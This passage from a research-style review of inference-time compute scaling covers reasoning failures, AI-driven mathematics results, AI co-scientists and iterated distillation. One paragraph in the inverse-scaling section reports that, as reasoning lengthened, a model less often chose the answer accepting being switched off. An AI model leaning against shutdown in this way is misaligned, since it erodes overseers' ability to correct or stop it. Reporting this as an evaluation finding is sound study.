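Inference scaling accounts for only part of that remainder, alongside better RL and other improvements. Ord's shares of 63% to 92% describe one pair of models at the start of the period, and there is no good reason to apply them to later models. Those models often reached the same score with fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath and McFadyen and colleagues found on most of their benchmarks. Longer answers probably explain most of the first jump in mathematics and science scores, and a smaller but unknown share of the progress since.

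The newest evidence of acceleration points to another cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in Anthropic's research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. This research also uses inference compute, but Anthropic pays for it once, whereas users don't pay for it again with each task. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

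Developers could measure the share directly by training several models from the same base with different amounts of RL and testing each one at the same set of token budgets. Outsiders can rarely do this with leading models, because companies seldom release the base model or say how much RL they used.

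## Where does more reasoning fail to help or do harm?

Extra compute sometimes doesn't improve the answer and sometimes makes it worse, for four main reasons. The problem may be too hard for the model however much compute it uses. The task may have so many steps that the model is likely to get one wrong. The model may have no way to check its work. Or it may find the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one.

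### Puzzles beyond the model

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made the best-known case that reasoning models have a hard limit. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested such models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent without their own agent present. The main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, could use up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

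On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed almost every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

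Lawsen (2025) raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. First, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the simulator counted these cases as failures. Second, a Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only about 12 disks, and models sometimes stopped early because the list was getting too long. Third, when Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials of this test.

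Apple's revised paper drops the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but its main result still holds. The models failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Solving an eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that the models stop early without being forced to. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a wrong move near the start. The program is a better objection for anyone who only wants the puzzle solved. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand.

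Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, which leaves some room for doubt. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 25 more than a quarter of the time. In that case, more attempts might have produced a correct solution, and the simulator could have identified it.

Later tests found similar limits. The Decoder reports that a Spanish team split the Tower of Hanoi into smaller tasks for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The approach worked reasonably well up to seven disks but collapsed at eight. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply past a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

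Utsho and colleagues see such sudden drops as a sign that the models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. But *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an Alignment Forum reply to the Apple paper, warns against overlooking mundane explanations, and these drops have an obvious one.

### Small errors over many steps

Small errors add up here as they do in long agent runs. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and a single error ruins the result, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ, which is the familiar 37% for 100 steps at 99% each. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so success drops suddenly even if the model is equally reliable at every move. This is what happens at 99.5% per move:

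| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A sudden drop is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason. But a constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

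*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied how such errors arise by giving models both the plan and the facts they needed. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, then a series of words from the list, and had to keep a running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. Its accuracy on each new step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3's reasoning models did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

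Here, more reasoning was the remedy. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If every error were fatal, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal at this level. Solving pᵗ = s for the number of steps gives

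t = ln(s) / ln(p),

so a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693.

Checking each step changes the chance of success even more. Suppose the model still gets 1% of steps wrong, but a check after each step catches 90% of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and lets the model try again. About 0.1% of steps then still end up wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. For 500 steps, it rises from 0.7% to about 60%. If a check takes as much compute as a step, checking and retrying roughly double the total compute. Matching these success rates by repeating the whole task would take 5 runs for 100 steps and about 140 runs for 500 steps, plus a perfect check of the final results.

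These figures assume that the model can undo its mistakes. A check that comes after an agent has deleted the only copy of a file is too late. The errors may also not be independent. If a model misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine, its average error rate is still 1%, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks. Having the same model check its work may not help much with the tenth task, because the misunderstanding affects the check as well. *LEAD* (2026) describes a method that shows the model only the current state of a puzzle and asks for one move at a time. This keeps earlier mistakes from confusing the model, but it also prevents the model from noticing that a mistake led to the current state.

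### How success falls as problems grow

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the decline directly. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on four simple tasks: adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, telling whether a string contains an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500 elements, with 100 problems at each size, and the models could write up to 75,000 tokens. Leaving aside lucky guesses, success fell roughly as

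chance of success ≈ e^(−n/ν),

where n is the size of the problem and ν is the size at which success is down to about 37%. For addition, ν rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. This is the same curve as pᵗ, with an error rate of 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest. Doubling the parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so doubling ν took about 2.7 times as many parameters.

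The larger models were more capable, but their correct answers were about as long as those of the smaller models. Since compute per token grows with the number of parameters, the largest model used about 47 times as much compute as the smallest to write an answer of the same length.

These results may not apply to the leading models. Distillation may have passed on R1's tendency to reason at length to all five models, which could explain why size made no difference. A large model trained with its own reinforcement learning and a penalty for length might learn to be brief. The comparison also mixes model size with other differences, because the four smaller models are based on Alibaba's Qwen and the largest on Meta's Llama. Laber and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they studied only one family of models.

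The measured error rates clearly don't carry over to other models and settings. GPT-5's error rate on the running-total test was about 27 times lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's error rate on addition, even though GPT-5 also had to look up each number. A model with access to tools could run a program instead. The exponential decline in accuracy is more likely to apply elsewhere, because it occurs whenever a model makes errors at a roughly constant rate per step and doesn't recover from them.

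### Tasks with no way to check the work

A model can recheck a long addition, which has a definite answer, but it may have nothing to check a forecast or a medical answer against. That may be one reason HealthBench scores stopped rising so early.

Longer reasoning can lead a model to give too much weight to plausible but weaker evidence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on them when it reasoned briefly, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. These factors sounded plausible but predicted grades less well, and the model's predictions got worse. Two other models showed the same clear trend when told to reason for longer, while most had mixed results. The harm largely disappeared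 when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades. These examples gave the models something to compare their guesses with, but also supplied new information.

A model's own judgement is a poor replacement for such evidence. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones. Voting across attempts doesn't solve the problem either when most of them share the same mistake.

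### Talked out of a right answer

The grades test was one of several that Gema and colleagues used to look for inverse scaling, where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the simplest task, they mentioned two items, such as an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statistics or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. They also used logic puzzles in which the model has to work out from clues who has which property.

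The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked for a certain amount of reasoning in the prompt, or had each model answer every question five times and compared the answers that used less reasoning with those that used more. With irrelevant statistics in the question, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as reasoning got longer, under both methods. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80% when the prompt asked for longer reasoning. R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only under the second method. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

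The second method can't show that length caused the errors. A model that makes a mistake may write more as it tries to correct it, so long answers would be wrong more often even if length did no harm. The drop in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence than the larger one in R1, because it also appeared when the researchers set the length. On the logic puzzles, the decline was clearer and more consistent under the second method. Standard arithmetic tests showed no inverse scaling, so these failures depend on the kind of question.

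The chains of thought suggest that models sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. Models also mistook simple questions for famous problems. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead of answering "one". Adding more distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

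Reasoning length also affected some answers about safety. On questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted it 60% of the time with little or no reasoning and 47% of the time with the most reasoning. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76% with more reasoning. Most other safety tests showed weak or noisy trends.

A little arithmetic shows why extra review can help on hard questions and do harm on easy ones. Suppose each review corrects a wrong answer with probability r and replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability b. After many reviews, accuracy settles at

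r / (r + b),

whatever it was at the start. With r = 20% and b = 5%, that is 80%. Questions that the model first got right 40% of the time improve, and questions that it first got right 98% of the time get worse. In practice, b is probably lower on easy questions, but it isn't zero. On small puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues often found a correct solution early in the chain of thought, followed by wrong ones. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) likewise describes accuracy that rises with length at first and then becomes unstable, with repetitive text and correct answers that the model later abandons.

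*Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports the main finding, but less directly. It repeated the comparison of shorter and longer answers on other benchmarks. Without distractions, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on two. With misleading material in the prompt, they were worse for every model and benchmark. The same doubt about cause and effect applies here.

*BrainBench* (2026) tested newer models on trick questions. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had the lowest score, 47%, and the much older GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 73%. But each score appears to be based on about 15 graded answers, so the gap may be only four answers, and the comparison is between two different models, not between more and less reasoning in the same model. On questions with a false premise, GPT-4o Mini scored 7%, while Claude Haiku and Opus scored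 100%.

### What predicts whether extra compute will help

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning does not in itself improve results. Extra compute works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and something reliable can choose among them or combine them. It is therefore worth checking first whether the model ever succeeds and whether anything can recognise a success. Checking whether the model ever succeeds can take many attempts. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures.

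For long tasks, it also matters how soon errors are found and whether the agent can undo them. A larger budget allows more corrections if tests run after every change, but if the only test comes at the end, much of the budget may go into work built on an early mistake. Hariri and colleagues warn against treating one long chain, many attempts and a search as interchangeable uses of a single budget, since they fail in different ways. A model that tends to abandon right answers as it keeps reasoning may do better with several short attempts than with one long one.

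The most direct test is to run a sample of tasks with known answers at two reasoning budgets and count how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made a similar comparison on 149 altered versions of familiar puzzles, though between different models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed and failed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, the counts were 33 and 18. For Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were 37 and 25, so losses offset most of the gains.

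## What has it done for mathematics and the natural sciences?

Mathematics has gained the most so far, because a proof checker can identify a valid proof among any number of attempts. A biologist with a thousand hypotheses can test only a few, and each test may take months.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) includes a problem-setter's account of the tier and describes the problems as ones a professional mathematician would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. Each has a definite final answer, so grading is easy. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems.

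Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved more math problems in two attempts than in one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved six of the 48 non-public problems (13%) in each of two runs. Four of the problems were the same in both runs, so it solved eight in total (17%). The runs used the same model but different software, which may account for some of the difference between them.

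Google's AI co-mathematician gives a larger comparison of this kind. Zheng and colleagues describe it in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). It runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and spends its compute in three ways:

- agents follow several lines of investigation on the same problem in parallel;
- their work has to go through cycles of review, which the agents can't skip;
- the agents have tools to help with the mathematics.

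The parallel branches protect against a wrong first approach, and the reviews are meant to catch mistakes before later steps build on them. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers saw neither. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%, or about nine problems. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no system had solved before and failed two that others had solved.

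Both scores come from the same trained model, so better training does not explain any of the 14-problem difference. Extra compute may not explain all of it, because the system also had tools and a fixed review procedure. Separating these effects would require giving Gemini the same tools and the same number of tokens for repeated attempts without the review procedure.

In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, which fits 40 right answers out of 41, with the two public samples left out as before. Epoch AI had removed seven faulty problems from the set in June and corrected 12 others, according to systems-analysis.ru. These changes can't explain the rise, because Astra missed at most one of the unchanged problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the original problems and their solutions, but at least 13 of the problems it couldn't see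 remained in the set, and Astra missed at most one of those.

The 48% and 97.6% scores involve models from different companies, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from training and how much from inference. Still, within four months a new model had overtaken an elaborate system built on an older one.

### What does a solved problem cost?

Tier 4 problems have known answers, but Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised all of them. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

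Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. At equal spending, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra went on to solve the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, so its lead reflects a better model rather than luck.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent setups. These brought the number of solved conjectures to five and the total cost of all attempts to over $220,000. That total includes repeat solutions of conjectures Astra had already solved and 172 failed attempts at 56 others.

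The benchmark run cost about $37,000 by Adamczewski and Bloom's own figures, not the roughly $20,000 they give, which seems to be 68 times $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half as high. The attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom left out a third solution because it had actually cost $405.

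| | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, with the $300 limit applied | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| Benchmark run, as actually spent | 3 | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

The three further solutions cost about $67,000 each by the published figures, but by actual spending there were only two, at about $92,000 each. Spending 11 times as much raised the share solved from 3% to 7%. This resembles the logarithmic returns on other benchmarks, although Epoch AI did not design these attempts to measure a scaling curve.

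The 14 successful attempts together cost $4,566, about 2% of the total, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Nearly all the remaining money went to attempts on conjectures Astra couldn't solve. A mathematician who could tell in advance which problems Astra could solve would pay a few hundred dollars each for most of them.

Astra might still solve some of the other conjectures with more attempts. It succeeded in only one of three attempts on two of the five conjectures it solved. It made about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures it repeatedly failed to solve, and a conjecture with a one-in-three chance per attempt would go unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time.

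Having to write proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The proof relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library, so the Lean version had to prove that result too. A model may therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it can write the argument in Lean.

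### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's most expensive known effort concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed in this way when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

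The work began on 1 September 2026, with groups of agents assigned to all the open Millennium problems and several others. Nearly 100 agents solved a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the new solution into their prompts. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

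The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If the 10,000 agents wrote all of them, each wrote about 13 million on average, which is within the range that McFadyen and colleagues allowed a single agent on ordinary benchmarks. The total was large because many agents worked in parallel. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the cost of compute for the Millennium problems at millions of dollars.

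This result can't show what the 10,000 agents contributed, because OpenAI was also using a new model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and it switched to a further-trained version during the effort. The staff's decisions also mattered, especially the one to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after they succeeded with the easier problem.

Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI had heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had adopted their method. OpenAI said that rumours had prompted its effort but that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not at first rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products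 had helped to improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI's next release gives a better idea of what the new model could do with less compute. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, which solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. An average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

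According to the release, the model tried about 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of such thinking for each group of results.

Companies often don't report how many problems their models failed to solve. In August, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten long-standing problems, each for less than $2,000 of compute. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who makes the same complaint about AI mathematics in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

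The October results suggest that training contributed a great deal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. Epoch AI had solved only five with Astra, even after repeated attempts and larger budgets. The comparison isn't fair, because OpenAI's model didn't have to write its proofs in Lean within a $300 budget. But when a single agent solves in hours what an older model failed to solve in several long attempts, the improvement probably comes more from training than from inference compute.

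### How much has anyone verified?

The Navier–Stokes proof has passed Lean's checks, and Quanta Magazine reports this has given mathematicians confidence in it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

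The version of the problem without an outside force is less certain. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims to solve it, but they did not include a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result at that point. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs in the October manuscripts and promised more. The other proofs still depend on human referees.

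The most thoroughly checked result is also the most famous. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

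1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because a computer can verify a correct proof of the wrong statement. The fourth guards against a bug in any one checker, since separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

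Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much inference compute this proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed it. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from Alpöge's own account. In that account, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the work also drew on another company's model.

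### Proofs that nobody has read

No person has read the whole Riemann proof. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

Some mathematicians consider this a serious failing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?". Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for its ideas, which they can use elsewhere. Some, such as Tao, expect people to digest the argument eventually, and Alpöge himself thinks someone will soon simplify it a great deal.

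Human checking is slow even for proofs of normal length. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 expert referees reviewed 39 AI-written solutions, with two or three referees for each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need between about 1,400 and 2,200 reviews. Lean removes much of this work when the only question is whether a proof is correct, but it can't be used to check whether the result is interesting or whether the manuscript credits earlier work or contains a new idea.

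### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

In the natural sciences, a model can generate and compare hypotheses, but only an experiment can test them. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), compares hypotheses in a tournament. A scientist describes a research goal, and agents running on Gemini 2.0 propose and criticise hypotheses. Another agent pairs the hypotheses in simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating based on its wins and losses. The system then refines and combines the best ones and holds further debates.

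Across 203 research goals, the AI co-scientist's ratings of its best hypotheses rose as it used more compute. Because it rated its own work, part of the rise may come from hypotheses that it overrated. Gottweis and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the ratings reflect quality. On GPQA Diamond, where the right answers are known, higher-rated answers were more often correct. Experts who compared results for 11 research goals also preferred the co-scientist's output, on average, to that of other models.

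Researchers tested a few of the hypotheses. Some drugs that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory, and some of its suggested targets for liver scarring had the desired effect in small clusters of human liver tissue. These tests show that the system can produce workable ideas, but not that more compute produced better ones. Showing that would require testing hypotheses from short and long searches side by side.

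The best-known case needs more caution. After years of studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a group at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses. The co-scientist ranked the same answer first within two days. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group that already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. The system still had to work out that the tails come from different viruses, but that was a smaller step than it first appeared.

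Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also used the results of experiments to plan the next ones. In 2025 it searched for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed drugs, people tested them on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed more. This process identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate. The evidence comes from cells, so much more testing is needed to show whether the drug helps patients.

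### Do experiments limit the speed-up?

The main argument for a limit is that thinking takes up only part of the time in most sciences. Suppose researchers on a ten-year drug project spend two years on ideas and analysis and eight years testing four candidates one after another, and only the last one works. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast.

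Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He agrees that cells grow at their own speed, existing data may be too poor to answer a question, and people and institutions take time to act. But he argues that intelligence also changes which experiments people run. In the example, if better reasoning put the successful candidate second instead of fourth, testing would take four years and the project would be 2.5 times as fast. If the laboratory could test all four candidates at once, testing would take two years. Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs have small or unclear effects, so a much better drug would need less testing.

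These replies depend on models choosing better experiments. There is still little evidence that they do, because the published laboratory tests cover only a few hypotheses and rarely compare them with what experts would have tried anyway. Testing candidates in parallel saves time but not money. Simulations could replace some experiments, but only where researchers have enough data to confirm that the simulation is accurate.

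Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each much faster than a person, so even in this optimistic forecast he assumes that experiments and institutions will hold back most of the potential gain.

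## Does it speed up AI research itself?

Inference compute could speed up AI research in two ways. First, a company can run thousands of copies of a model as researchers that write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model. The leading companies already do this on a large scale, but people disagree about how much it helps. Second, a company can let a model work on problems for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers without as much reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. This worked very well in the game of Go, but outsiders don't know how far companies have taken it with language models.

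### Amplify, distil, repeat

Ord calls the second method iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using extra inference compute to get better results from an existing model. Distillation means training a model to produce those results directly. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which began as a random network that looked at a Go board and estimated which move a skilled player would make and who would win. Its training repeated three steps:

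1. Two copies of the network play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program calls the network thousands of times to look ahead, so the copies play much better than the network could alone.
2. Further training brings the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the search chose, and its estimates of who is winning closer to the actual results.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games.

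After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. By then its Elo rating was 5,185 with search, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

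*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, explains that the network stopped improving because it could no longer get better at predicting what the search would choose. It had absorbed only part of the search's strength. Without search, it was still 2,130 Elo points weaker than with it, which implies odds of about 200,000 to one against the network playing alone.

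### From Go to language models

To do the same with a language model, a company would let an ordinary model reason at length, train the next model to give the same final answers directly, and then repeat the process. Ord suggests that each round could take much less time than a new pre-training run. Companies already use parts of this method. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on correct answers from an earlier version, and Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. But in October 2025 he wrote that no laboratory had been seen to make the full loop work for language models, and that it was unclear whether any would.

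One obstacle is checking answers. The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero got a correct signal from every game. Similar checks exist for proofs and programs, but not for essays or research plans.

A weak check doesn't always stop the loop. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the check accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. About 88% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model trains on those answers and learns to be right 88% of the time, the same check will accept a set of answers that is 97% right in the following round.

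The loop does stall if the check keeps making the same mistake. Suppose that for one question in ten, the check always accepts a particular plausible but wrong answer. That answer enters the training data in every round, and each new model gives it more often. A vote among many attempts can't correct this, because more and more of them give that wrong answer.

Compute is another limit. Suppose each round needs 10 million good answers, and the model makes 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens to get each one. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, a round takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13% of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could run a few such rounds, but 1,160 of them would take as much compute as about 150 training runs. A language model would therefore have to improve much more in each round than AlphaGo Zero did.

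### Progress out of public view

When a company uses more inference compute to serve its customers, the public can see what its models can do. Ord worries that a company could instead use that compute in training and make its best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Governments would then make decisions with outdated information, and the eventual release would be a greater shock. He therefore argues for requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

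A gap between internal and public models already exists, whether or not companies use this loop. Outsiders know about the unreleased model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. This should help, but they may not be able to share what they find, just as METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic in October.

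### An agent that designs sampling methods

AutoTTS is a small, well-documented example of AI doing AI research. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code design better ways to use inference compute. The agent wrote controllers, programs that manage several chains of thought at once. A controller decides when to start a new chain, continue one, look at its current answer or drop it, and when to stop and give a final answer.

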